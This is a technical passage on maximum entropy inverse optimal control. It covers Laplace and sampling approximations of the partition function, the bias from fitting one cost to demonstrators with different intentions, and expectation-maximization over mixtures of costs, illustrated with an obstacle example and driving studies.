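A route's width can affect its probability as much as its minimum cost does. If two routes have the same minimum cost but one leaves twice as much room for variation in one direction, the model gives the wider route a probability of two thirds. Small differences in width multiply across dimensions, so a route that is 10% wider in each of ten directions gets a probability of 72%, nearly the same as if its minimum cost were lower by 1. If people use a narrow route and one twice as wide equally often, the fitted model gives the narrow route a minimum cost that is lower by log 2, or 0.69.

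Whether people favour wide routes in this way is an empirical question. They have some reason to, because mistakes are less serious on a wide route. But someone who first picks a side and then steers carefully has little reason to care how many near-optimal variants each side has.

The same formula is useful for planning with a known cost. *Maximum Entropy Differential Dynamic Programming* (So, Wang and Theodorou, 2021) keeps several candidate trajectories, computes a Gaussian policy around each, and weights the policies by depth and curvature. It divides the cost by a temperature α, which changes the first term above to (c₂ − c₁)/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 changes the 73/27 split to 88/12, and as α approaches zero, the probability of the lowest-cost route approaches 1. In cost learning, increasing the overall scale of the cost has the same effect.

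In simulation, So and colleagues compared their planner with a standard one that improves a single trajectory and can get stuck on a poor route. For a point moving through a maze, keeping several candidates cut the average final cost from 32.25 to 1.76, while adding randomness around a single candidate cut it only to 10.76. For a car, a quadcopter and a robot arm, keeping several candidates cut the cost by 29% to 45%.

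Adding up separate basins is accurate only if they barely overlap. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026), which also combines several trajectories into one control policy, relies on each trajectory's contribution being negligible far from that trajectory.

### Levine and Koltun's local likelihood

Learning a cost by maximum likelihood requires the partition function for every cost the algorithm tries. Levine and Koltun avoid computing it over all trajectories with a Laplace approximation, which approximates a distribution near one point with a Gaussian. They write their method in terms of rewards, but the derivation is the same for costs.

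The probability of a demonstrated control sequence u is

p(u) = exp(−c(u)) / ∫ exp(−c(v)) dv,

where v runs over all possible control sequences. They expand the cost around the demonstration itself:

c(v) ≈ c(u) + (v − u)ᵀg + ½(v − u)ᵀH(v − u),

where g is the gradient of the cost at u and H is the Hessian there. After this substitution, exp(−c(u)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The remaining integral is Gaussian, which leaves

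log p(u) ≈ −½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The quantity ½gᵀH⁻¹g is the amount by which the demonstrator could still have lowered the cost, according to the quadratic approximation. It is zero if the demonstration lies at a local minimum. On its own, this term would allow a cost that is the same everywhere, since its gradient is zero too. The term ½ log|H| rules that out by favouring costs that rise steeply around the demonstration. The algorithm fits the cost by adjusting the feature weights to maximise the summed log likelihood of all the demonstrations.

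The approximation expands the cost around each demonstration separately, so it does not average the two routes. A demonstration on the left favours costs with a steep minimum near the left route, and one on the right favours costs with a steep minimum near the right route. The cost 12.5(y² − 1)² has both minima. If the algorithm can choose only from quadratic costs, however, the expansion is exact and the best fit is again the average.

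The cancellation of exp(−c(u)) has a drawback. When the basins are well separated, the exact log likelihood of a demonstration in basin k splits into two parts:

log p(u) = log p(u | basin k) + log Pₖ.

The Laplace likelihood approximates the distribution of trajectories within each basin, but it normalises each basin separately and so ignores how often people choose each route.

Suppose the cost includes a feature that is 0 to the left of the obstacle, 1 to the right, and changes smoothly in between. If 80% of people pass on the right, the exact likelihood gives this feature a weight of −log 4 (about −1.39), which lowers the cost of the right route. The feature is flat wherever there are demonstrations, so its gradient and Hessian are zero there and its weight does not affect the Laplace likelihood. That likelihood is therefore the same whether the learned cost predicts an 80/20 split or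 a 1/99 split. For the same reason, it does not penalise a cost for having a third, very deep basin that nobody used.

Ignoring the choice of route can also be an advantage. Levine and Koltun point out that a skilled driver might take every turn perfectly on a poor route to the destination. Suppose the right route costs 2 less than the left, but people perfect whichever route they happened to try first, and half use each. Fitting with the exact likelihood would wrongly give the two routes the same cost. The Laplace likelihood requires only that each demonstration be close to a local optimum.

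### The navigation experiment

Levine and Koltun tested this on a simulated task in which an agent moves across a plane in continuous steps. The true reward had a peak in the centre with four pits around it, and it penalised each step by the square of its length. The learning algorithms received a grid of 25 Gaussian bumps and the squared step length as features.

Some of the training examples were globally optimal paths, which the experimenters found by searching a discretised version of the task. They made the rest, which were only locally optimal, by starting from random actions and improving them with local optimisation. They repeated each test eight times with new starting positions. To score a learned reward, they planned the best paths under it from 32 new positions and measured how far the true reward of those paths fell below the true optimum.

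The linear-reward and nonlinear-reward versions of their method both converged to the correct policy, whether the examples were globally or locally optimal. The linear version needed fewer examples because the features suited the true reward. The standard maximum entropy method, which assumes global optimality, did not converge to the correct policy from locally optimal examples, however many it received. It also used a discrete grid, which introduced other errors, so the gap between the methods does not reflect the optimality assumption alone.

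The features probably helped the local method recover a global reward. The weight of a Gaussian bump sets both its height and its slope, so a path that curves around a pit carries information about the pit's depth. The left-right feature in the obstacle example doesn't link local slope to overall cost in this way. The experiment therefore supports learning from locally optimal paths when the features provide that link, but it does not test whether the method can learn how often people choose each route. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods that assume global optimality can learn more from each example when the examples really are globally optimal.

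The local approximation also requires differentiable features. It can fail if a demonstration lies on a ridge of the cost instead of in a valley, because H is then not positive definite and the log determinant may not exist. Levine and Koltun handle this by adding an artificial curvature term and gradually reducing it to zero.

Even within one basin, the predicted spread can be wrong if the cost is not quadratic. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extended the method to two interacting agents and simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a zebra crossing. The local approximation underestimated the variation in the car's movements compared with a solution computed on a grid. It predicted the pedestrian's variation well when the pedestrian's rewards were all quadratic.

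### Estimating the partition function from samples

To take account of how often people choose each route, an algorithm needs an estimate of the whole partition function. One way to get it is importance sampling, which draws M trajectories from a distribution q that is easy to sample and corrects for the difference between q and the model:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this estimate is unbiased if q gives every trajectory a positive probability. That guarantee helps little in practice if q covers only one mode.

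In the obstacle example with two equal basins, suppose q is a Gaussian centred on the right route with standard deviation 0.1. Almost every sample gives an estimate of half the true value of the partition function Z. The estimate is correct on average only because a sample from the left basin would receive an enormous weight, but the chance of drawing a sample to the left of zero is less than one in 10²³. An engineer would see a stable estimate and no sign that half of Z was missing.

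This error can destabilise learning. Each update lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the sampled trajectories, in proportion to their weights. If the demonstrators use both routes equally and the sampler visits only the right one, nothing stops the cost of the left route from falling. Lowering it by 1 reduces the average cost of the demonstrations by 0.5 and leaves the estimate of log Z unchanged, so the training objective can improve without limit. *Guided Cost Learning* reports that its objective frequently became unbounded when the batches of samples were small and did not include demonstrations.

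That 2016 method trains its sampler, a Gaussian distribution over trajectories, while it learns the cost. Training the sampler minimises its expected cost minus its entropy, which is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the sampler to the current model. This usually makes a single Gaussian concentrate on one route, so the sampler can perform the task well but still estimate Z poorly.

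Conversely, the wide Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01 is a bad plan for passing the obstacle but a tolerable sampler. It wastes many samples inside the obstacle but reaches both routes, and with 100 samples its estimate of Z has a typical error of about 22%. Guided cost learning can start from a broad distribution fitted to the demonstrations, and it keeps old samples as the sampler changes, so it may retain some of the early coverage of both routes.

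The method also adds the demonstrations to the samples. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* explains that this is meant to cover low-cost trajectories the sampler misses. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as one of the tricks the method needs to work in practice.

Weighting the demonstrations correctly, however, requires their probability density, which guided cost learning estimates with a single Gaussian. For the obstacle data, that Gaussian gives each route about an eighth of its true peak density. If the sampler has settled on the right-hand route and supplies as many trajectories as the demonstrators do, the algorithm gives the left-hand demonstrations much too large a weight. It then estimates that the model assigns about 81% of its probability to the left-hand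 route, when the correct figure is 50%. Training would then raise the left-hand route's cost, even though that cost was already correct.

*Guided Cost Learning* found the single Gaussian accurate enough in a test with a simulated point mass. The demonstrations came from four known Gaussian distributions, each with a different starting position. The test did not include several routes from the same start, so it provides little evidence about multimodal demonstrations. *A Connection* suggests estimating the density of the demonstrations with the current cost model, which could represent both routes, instead of the single Gaussian.

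Including demonstrations doesn't help with low-cost regions that neither the demonstrators nor the sampler visited. This may be one reason learned costs can work poorly in new situations, though limited training data is another. When guided cost learning was tested on an almond-pouring task, the policy it trained along with the cost had a success rate of 84.7%, compared with 34% for policies trained afterwards on the learned cost alone. *Guided Cost Learning* notes that for complex skills, the learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally.

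### Reducing each route to one trajectory

Some methods replace the samples with one or more optimised trajectories, which is faster but can distort the probabilities of the routes. In a quadratic basin, the average cost of a trajectory drawn from the model exceeds the minimum by ½ for each dimension. With 20 control values, a method that uses only the lowest-cost trajectory therefore underestimates the average cost by 10.

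Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this error affects models of pedestrians. An earlier method, which represented the distribution by points at its modes, underestimated the features of real walking and so gave too much probability to very unlikely combinations of passing on the left or right. The method treated people's ordinary variation as evidence that they often chose bad routes.

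Their own model has a probability for each combination of left and right choices and a continuous distribution of trajectories within each combination. They find the combinations using a graph of the paths around the obstacles, then sample trajectories within each one using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to move towards likely regions.

A minor part of an algorithm can also reintroduce averaging. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only the latest generated trajectory when estimating the partition function, because this made learning converge faster. With several demonstrations, it accepts or rejects each update based on the generated trajectory's mean squared distance from all of them, which the average trajectory minimises. This test may be harmless for reaching movements that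 follow similar paths, but in the obstacle example it would favour updates that move the trajectory into the obstacle.

### What Langevin sampling changes

Langevin sampling draws trajectories from the current cost model without training a separate sampler. It starts with a control sequence and repeatedly applies the update

uₛ₊₁ = uₛ − (δ²/2) ∇c(uₛ) + δzₛ,

where s counts the updates, δ is the step size, ∇c is the gradient of the cost and zₛ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the trajectory downhill, and the noise spreads the samples around the minimum and occasionally carries one into another basin. With small steps and enough time, the samples visit each basin in proportion to its probability.

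Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, used 64 updates per sample to learn costs from recorded driving. They compared the method with Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation and with two methods that use a single optimised trajectory. These two were gradient descent, which is the same update without the noise, and the iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a standard trajectory optimiser. The table gives the errors in the predicted positions, in metres.

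| Method | Curved highway, 3 seconds ahead | Busy traffic, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.987 | 4.530 |
| iLQR | 0.786 | 1.874 |
| Gradient descent | 0.660 | 2.138 |
| Langevin sampling, average error | 0.637 | 1.860 |

Langevin sampling had the lowest error on both data sets, but the better of the two optimisers came within 4% of it each time. Most of the improvement over the Laplace approximation therefore did not depend on sampling several modes. The error measure also compares each prediction with the one path the driver took, so predicting a second valid route does not lower the error.

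Short chains of updates are unlikely to move between well-separated routes. In the obstacle example, the noise has to push a sample over a cost barrier of 12.5. Kramers' formula, a standard estimate for random motion across a barrier, gives an average of roughly 100 million updates per crossing with a step size of 0.02. Xu and colleagues acknowledge, for a related inference problem, that even long Langevin chains easily become trapped in local modes.

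Starting chains in both basins would cover both routes but would not give their probabilities. If half the chains start on each side and none cross, the samples will always split 50/50, whatever the cost. When 80% of the demonstrators use the right route, the algorithm will keep lowering that route's cost to try to match the 80% share, but the split will not change. To avoid this, it would have to weight the samples from each basin by the basin's depth and curvature, as So and colleagues do for planning.

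Recent papers contain the parts of such a method, but none seems to combine them to learn continuous costs. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the partition function by importance sampling from the current policy. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) weights each trajectory individually, which represents the partition function better with fewer trajectories, but it does not explicitly divide the trajectories into routes. *Beyond Pure Sampling* keeps several routes in continuous control, but with a cost that is already known.

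*GoIRL* (2025), a method for predicting vehicle movements, learns one reward that can produce several plans. It converts recorded trajectories into sequences of cells on a two-dimensional grid, where it can compute a maximum entropy policy by working through the possible moves. It then samples several plans from that policy and uses a neural network to turn each into a smooth curve. The grid makes it practical to compare different routes, but the reward applies to the coarse plan, not the full continuous motion.

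## What happens when one cost is fitted to people who want different things

Suppose the obstacle data come from two people, one who wants to pass at −1 and the other at +1, and an engineer who doesn't know this fits one cost to all the recordings.

### Two targets and one quadratic cost

The engineer chooses a quadratic cost,

c(y) = ½λ(y − m)²,

where m is the target and the weight λ sets how steeply the cost rises away from it. This form is correct for each person. The cost 50(y + 1)² has m = −1 and λ = 100, and 50(y − 1)² has m = +1 and the same weight.

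Under the maximum entropy model, this cost gives a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1/λ, so fitting it is again moment matching. With the first person's recordings alone, the mean is −1 and the variance is 0.01, so the fit recovers the true cost. With both people's recordings, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.01, so the fitted cost has m = 0 and λ = 0.99.

The fitted target is in the middle of the obstacle, where neither person wants to be. The fitted weight is about a hundredth of the true one, because a model with one target can fit the distance between the two groups only as carelessness. An engineer who trusted this cost would think people hardly mind where they pass, since passing half a unit off target has a cost of only 0.12 under the pooled fit, compared with 12.5 for either person.

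The low weight leads to a poor choice of position even if someone corrects the target. Suppose the robot learns that its passenger wants to pass at +1, but keeps the pooled weight, λ = 0.99. It must also account for a second cost, ½(y − 3)², because a turn further on is easier to make from the right. With the passenger's true weight, the best position is 1.02. With the pooled weight, it is 2.0, one unit from the passenger's target.

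Pooling does little harm when people want nearly the same thing. If two equally common targets each lie a distance d from their midpoint, the pooled weight is

λ = 1 / (0.01 + d²).

The weight is 96 when d is 0.02 and 50 when d is 0.1. In the second case, the targets are two standard deviations apart, which is too close for the pooled positions to form two peaks. A plot of the data would show a single group even though the weight has halved, so looking for separate modes is not a reliable way to find out whether people have different costs.

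### A route that nobody took

The same thing can happen without Gaussians or continuous positions. Suppose drivers can reach a town by motorway, by coast road, or by a route that is half of each. Each route has two features, its share of motorway and its share of coast road, so the three routes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Half the drivers take the motorway, half take the coast road and nobody takes the mixed route.

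It is simpler to use rewards here. A linear reward with weights θ₁ and θ₂ gives the three routes

r₁ = θ₁,  r₂ = θ₂,  r₃ = ½(θ₁ + θ₂).

The drivers' average features are (0.5, 0.5), and the maximum entropy model has to match them. If θ₁ were larger than θ₂, the motorway route would be more likely than the coast route, and the model would predict too much motorway. The two weights must therefore be equal, so all three routes have the same reward and each gets a probability of one third.

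The averages match, since ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.5, but a third of the probability falls on a route that nobody took. The fitted reward is also the same for the motorway and the coast, even though the drivers may have strong preferences. With weights of (10, 0) for one group and (0, 10) for the other, each driver would take their favourite route more than 99% of the time.

A better optimiser would not change the result. The mixed route's reward is always halfway between those of the other two, so no choice of weights can give both popular routes a higher reward than the mixed one. An uneven split reduces the problem only a little. If 80% of drivers take the motorway and 20% take the coast, the model predicts 68% and 8%, and puts the remaining 24% on the mixed route.

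### What matching the averages guarantees

Both examples follow from how maximum likelihood fits a linear reward. If f(τ) is the list of a trajectory's features, its log probability is θ·f(τ) − log Z(θ). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard result that the gradient of the likelihood is the difference between the demonstrated features and the features the model expects. At the best fit the difference is zero. If group k supplies a share πₖ of the demonstrations and has average features f̄ₖ, then

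expected features under the pooled model = Σₖ πₖ f̄ₖ.

The fit depends on the demonstrations only through one overall average, which contains no record of who did what.

According to Ziebart and colleagues, feature matching guarantees that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever reward the demonstrator was pursuing. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the average features, so two policies with the same average features have the same expected reward.

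The proof assumes one demonstrator. With several, it still applies to each person's reward, but the average features now belong to the whole population. For person j, with weights θⱼ,

expected reward under the pooled model = θⱼ · Σₖ πₖ f̄ₖ = Σₖ πₖ (θⱼ · f̄ₖ).

The right-hand side is the average value to person j of everyone's behaviour, so each person is guaranteed only what they would get on average if a randomly chosen demonstrator acted for them.

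A driver with weights (10, 0) earns 10 on the motorway route and 0 on the coast route, so the pooled model gives that driver an average of 5. In the obstacle example, each person's own behaviour has an average cost of 0.5 to them, and the other person's behaviour has an average cost of 200.5. Paths drawn from the pooled model have an average cost of 100.5 to each person, which is the mean of those two figures.

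The guarantee applies to a robot that draws its behaviour from the fitted model. A robot that takes the lowest-cost path instead would pass at 0. This compromise has a cost of only 50 for each person, but that figure includes no penalty for hitting the obstacle, because each person's cost already kept them well away from it. Even without the obstacle, whether a robot should compromise between people's objectives is a separate question from whether it has inferred them correctly.

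Pooling also tends to make people's behaviour look more random than it is. The pooled maximum entropy model is the most random distribution that matches the population's average features. It is therefore at least as random as the population's actual behaviour, which is at least as random as individuals' behaviour is on average.

### Why the pooled weights are not the average weights

Pooling averages the features but not the weights. In the obstacle example, the two people's costs are, up to a constant, 50y² + 100y and 50y² − 100y. Averaging their weights would give 50y², which has its target at 0 and predicts that nearly everyone will pass within 0.3 of the obstacle's centre. The pooled fit is 0.495y², which has the same target but spreads the predicted positions across the obstacle and both gaps.

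The two averages differ because the expected features are a curved function of the weights. Suppose two people both aim for 0, one with a weight of 100 and the other with a weight of 1. Their positions have variances of 0.01 and 1. The pooled variance is 0.505, so the pooled weight is 1.98, while the average of the two weights is 50.5. The pooled weight here is the harmonic mean of the individual weights, which stays close to the smaller one, so the fitted cost greatly understates how careful the first person is.

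The two kinds of average agree if the engineer already knows that λ is 100 and fits only the target. The expected position is then proportional to the weight on y, so pooling averages the weights. The two averages are also close whenever people's weights differ only slightly.

An engineer who wants the average weights can fit each person separately and then average the results. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* to simulate drivers they have never observed. They fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles recorded at four junctions in Washington, D.C., then gave each new driver the mean parameters of vehicles making the same kind of movement at the same kind of junction. Averaging after fitting can also make predictions worse. Using the group mean for one parameter,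 the delay before a driver reacts to other vehicles, gave a prediction error of 7.66 metres, compared with 7.42 when they set the delay to zero.

### More data and more features

More demonstrations make the estimate of the average features more accurate, and Ziebart and colleagues note that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But the error they bound is the difference between a sample's average and the population's average, and the pooled fit is wrong even when it matches the population's average exactly. In the obstacle example, no demonstrator has the pooled target, yet increasing the number of recordings from 100 to 10,000 makes the engineer more certain of it by reducing its standard error from about 0.1 to about 0.01.

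Extra data can help reveal the mistake if the engineer also fits a model with two targets. That model's log likelihood is higher by about 1.6 per demonstration, or 160 for a hundred demonstrations. For the three routes, using a model with two kinds of driver increases the log likelihood by log 1.5, or about 0.41, per demonstration. These gains don't show that the groups have different intentions, since a single cost with two minima can fit the obstacle data just as well.

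Richer features can produce such a cost. The model's predictions then no longer show the averaging, but the preferences it infers are still wrong. Suppose the engineer adds a third feature that is 1 on the mixed route and 0 elsewhere. A large negative weight on this feature makes the mixed route very unlikely, and the model now predicts the recorded half-and-half split.

If roadworks then close the motorway route, this reward favours the coast route for everyone, because it scores the mixed route far below the other two. A driver with weights (10, 0) would rather take the mixed route, which is worth 5 to them, than the coast route, which is worth nothing. The original pooled reward scored these two routes equally, so the new feature made the choice worse for this driver even though it improved the fit to the recordings.

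The engineer could not have discovered this from the recorded choices alone. Drivers who want only the motorway, drivers who want only the coast road, and drivers who dislike changing roads would all avoid the mixed route while the other two were open. They differ in how they behave when their usual route is unavailable, so recordings of the same people in different situations are more useful than many recordings of one situation.

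### Three driving styles

Levine and Koltun avoided pooling the demonstrations by learning a separate reward for each driving style. In a fully continuous driving simulator, people demonstrated three styles: an aggressive driver who cuts off other cars, an evasive driver who goes fast but keeps clear of them, and a tailgater. The experimenters knew which style each recording showed.

They used the nonlinear version of their method, with sixteen 13-second examples. The features were speed, distance from the centre of the lane, and Gaussian bumps around the front, back and sides of the other cars. The learned reward was high in front of other cars for the aggressive driver, high behind them for the tailgater, and low near them for the evasive driver.

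Levine and Koltun had no true reward to compare the learned rewards with, so they planned new paths under each learned reward and compared them with human recordings that the algorithm had not seen. The paths in each comparison began from the same states. The table gives the average speed and the time spent within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Path | Average speed | Close behind another car | Close in front of another car |
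|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The learned paths reproduce the main differences between the styles. The match is closest for the aggressive driver and poorest for the tailgater, whose learned path is 18 km/h too slow and never gets close in front of another car. The comparison uses only three summary statistics, which different paths could share.

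Levine and Koltun did not report a pooled fit, so their experiment shows that separate rewards can work but does not measure how much worse a pooled reward would have done. The human figures give an idea of what a pooled model would have to match. Their averages, with each style counted equally, are 141 km/h, 36 seconds close behind other cars and 9 seconds close in front. A driver who matched these averages would spend about eight times as long close behind other cars as the evasive driver did, and about a third as long as the tailgater did.

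A pooled fit with their method might not produce this average driver. The method considers only the reward near each demonstration, so the pooled reward could have peaks both in front of and behind other cars. It would then imply that every driver likes both positions, which is also wrong for all three.

### Pooled and separate rewards on real roads

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison missing from the driving-style experiment. They used recordings from a busy stretch of US Highway 101 and fitted maximum entropy rewards with features for speed, comfort, the risk of getting too close, and the braking a driver forces on others. They approximated the partition function by generating about 30 candidate trajectories for each five-second segment, covering different speeds and the available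 lanes.

They learned a personal reward for each of 100 vehicles from 35 pieces of its driving and tested it on 15 other pieces. They learned the shared reward from 150 pieces pooled from 20 vehicles. The error was the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most probable predictions. It averaged 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres, or 30% more, with the shared one. Assuming constant velocity gave an error of 4.99 metres, so the shared reward still captured most of what was predictable.

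The comparison probably overstates the benefit of personal rewards. Each vehicle was on camera for only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 five-second pieces of its drive must overlap. Huang and colleagues chose the training pieces at random, so a personal reward was often tested on a manoeuvre that was partly in its training data. A personal reward can also fit features of that minute's traffic that are unrelated to the driver's preferences.

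The results with less accurate information fit this explanation. In the main test, the model used the recorded movements of the surrounding vehicles and changed them only where the predicted driver got in their way. When Huang and colleagues replaced these recordings with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres with personal rewards and 2.72 metres with the shared reward, narrowing the gap from 0.61 to 0.41 metres. The gap widened to 0.80 metres when they also used forecasts during training, so the shared reward was not more robust in every test.

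Khakpour and colleagues also tested a model with one maximum entropy reward for all 819 vehicles. In cross-validation, its position error was 0.93 metres larger than that of their own model, which used group means and treated the drivers as players in a game. Removing just the game from their model increased the error by only 0.33 metres. Pooling may account for part of the remaining difference, but the two models also had different cost terms and ways of generating trajectories.

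Their individual fits show why pooling remains attractive. For 71% of the vehicles they checked, the data did not determine how much weight the driver gave to avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, mainly because few of the recordings contained a close conflict. Two drivers with the same preferences can therefore receive very different fitted weights. A shared reward would combine the few informative recordings, but it would assume that everyone weighs conflicts alike.

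Pooling can be good enough when people's aims are similar. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective utility function" to 25 taxi drivers and gave the model each trip's destination, which removed the most obvious difference in intention. The model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. They did not fit the drivers individually, so the size of any loss from pooling is unknown.

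Outside driving, grouping people by what they want has had mixed results. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compares a learner that assumes one reward for everyone with a version that groups the demonstrations and learns a policy for each group. Both learn policies directly, so the comparison tests the assumption of a single intention, not the pooled-cost formula. The data came from 53 students who chose how to tackle each problem in an online probability course. Grouping raised the accuracy of predicting their choices from 74% to 80%.

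Islam then repeated the comparison on three sets of hospital records, predicting treatment decisions for patients at risk of septic shock. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, and AUC, which measures how well the model ranks cases. Higher is better for both.

| Hospital data | F1, one reward | F1, groups | AUC, one reward | AUC, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
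| CCHS | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Grouping clearly helped on MIMIC-III, but on each of the other two data sets it improved one measure and worsened the other. Islam attributes the difference to size, since MIMIC-III is about ten times as large as the others. Dividing a small data set leaves few demonstrations for each group, and the extra estimation error can cancel the benefit of removing the averaging bias. Unlike Levine and Koltun, Islam had no labels and inferred the groups from the demonstrations, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did in their comparison with pooled learning.

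## Fitting a mixture of costs by expectation-maximization

An engineer who knows the intention behind each recording only needs to fit one cost per intention, as Levine and Koltun did for their three driving styles. Without labels, the engineer has to find the groups and the costs together, because each depends on the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the costs, then alternates between sorting the recordings and refitting the costs.

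### The likelihood and the two steps

A mixture of costs treats each demonstration as the product of one of K intentions. Intention k has a cost cₖ and accounts for a share πₖ of the demonstrations. Under the maximum entropy model, demonstration τᵢ has probability

p(τᵢ) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(τᵢ),  where pₖ(τ) = exp(−cₖ(τ)) / Zₖ.

Each intention has its own partition function Zₖ. If the demonstrations come from different starting points or scenes, Zₖ also varies between demonstrations, because the set of possible trajectories changes.

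The log likelihood of the data is Σᵢ log p(τᵢ). The sum over intentions sits inside the logarithm, so the costs can't be fitted one at a time. EM gets around this by estimating the missing labels. The E-step (for "expectation") holds the costs fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute the responsibilities:

rᵢₖ = πₖ pₖ(τᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(τᵢ).

The M-step (for "maximization") holds the responsibilities fixed and maximises

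Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ [log πₖ + log pₖ(τᵢ)].

This is the log likelihood the data would have with known labels, averaged over the uncertainty about them. Its terms separate. The best proportions are the average responsibilities,

πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢₖ,

where N is the number of demonstrations. Each cost then minimises

Σᵢ rᵢₖ [cₖ(τᵢ) + log Zₖ],

which is ordinary inverse optimal control, except that demonstration i counts as a fraction rᵢₖ of a demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derived these steps for inverse reinforcement learning, and pointed out that an existing single-reward method can do the M-step once it accepts weighted data.

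A round of EM never lowers the likelihood. *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (Wu and Zhou, 2019) gives the standard argument. The E-step constructs a lower bound on the log likelihood that equals the log likelihood at the current parameters, and the M-step then maximises that bound.

If the costs are linear in a list of features f, the M-step makes each component match a weighted average,

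expected features under component k = Σᵢ rᵢₖ f(τᵢ) / Σᵢ rᵢₖ.

Fitting a single cost to everybody averages their demonstrations with equal weights. Each cost in a mixture also averages demonstrations, but weights them by the responsibilities, so the mixture helps only to the extent that the responsibilities separate people who want different things.

With two components, the responsibilities depend on

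log(rᵢ₁/rᵢ₂) = log(π₁/π₂) + c₂(τᵢ) − c₁(τᵢ) + log(Z₂/Z₁).

The last term keeps EM from assigning every demonstration mainly to the more tolerant cost. Suppose two people with equal mixture weights both aim for position 0, and the careful one has cost 50y² while the careless one has cost 0.5y². The careless person's cost is never higher, so without the partition functions that person would get at least half the responsibility for every demonstration. When the partition functions are included, the careful person gets 91% of the responsibility for a demonstration at 0, and more than half for any demonstration within about 0.22 of it.

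### Six positions and two targets

In a small version of the obstacle data, six people pass the obstacle at y = −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The engineer assumes two equally common intentions, with targets −g and +g and costs (y + g)²/(2v) and (y − g)²/(2v). The engineer fixes the noise variance v in advance, so EM estimates only g.

The responsibility of the right-hand component for position y is 1/(1 + exp(−2gy/v)). Subtracting the left-hand component's responsibility gives tanh(gy/v), which runs from −1, when the position certainly belongs on the left, to +1, when it certainly belongs on the right. The M-step then sets

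new g = mean of y tanh(gy/v).

Wu and Zhou derive the same update for a variance of 1.

With the correct noise level, v = 0.01, EM works quickly even from a poor start. If g begins at 0.01, both targets are in the middle of the obstacle. The E-step gives the right-hand component 88% of the responsibility for the person at 1.0, because its target is slightly closer to that person than the other component's is. The M-step moves g to 0.76, and one more round moves it to 1.00, where each component has the target of one group.

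However, the result depends on the assumed noise. The table shows the final value of g for several values of v when g starts at a nonzero value.

| Assumed variance, v | Assumed standard deviation | Final targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | ±1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | ±0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | ±0.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | ±0.14 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0 |

In the last row, both components aim at the centre of the obstacle. The reason is that tanh(x) is never larger than x when x is positive, so a round of EM can multiply g by at most

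(mean of y²) / v.

The mean of y² is about 1.007. If v is larger than this, every round shrinks g. With v = 1.1, g falls from the correct value of 1.00 to 0.72, 0.58, 0.48 and eventually 0. Restarting from another value does not help, because 0 is the only value the update leaves unchanged.

If the model assumes that people are too noisy, it fits the average again, even though it has room for two intentions. If people often miss their targets by a whole unit, six people aiming at 0 could plausibly end up at these six positions, so a second target doesn't improve the fit. The targets also move inwards before they merge. With v = 0.9, the right-hand component gets only 77% of the responsibility for the person at 1.0, so people on the left still pull its target towards them. Even with v = 0.5, where the targets are nearly right, a robot that draws positions from the fitted mixture would hit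 the obstacle about 24% of the time.

A single Gaussian fitted to the same six positions would also have a variance of 1.007, equal to the threshold. An engineer might well estimate people's noise from such a pooled fit and keep that value in the mixture. The two targets would then merge slowly, and each would still be about 0.12 from the centre after 100 rounds. Wu and Zhou found the same slow convergence for data that come from a single group, with the distance shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

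Estimating the noise along with the targets removes the threshold. For this symmetric model, *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models* (2019) gives the extra update

new v = mean of y² − (new g)².

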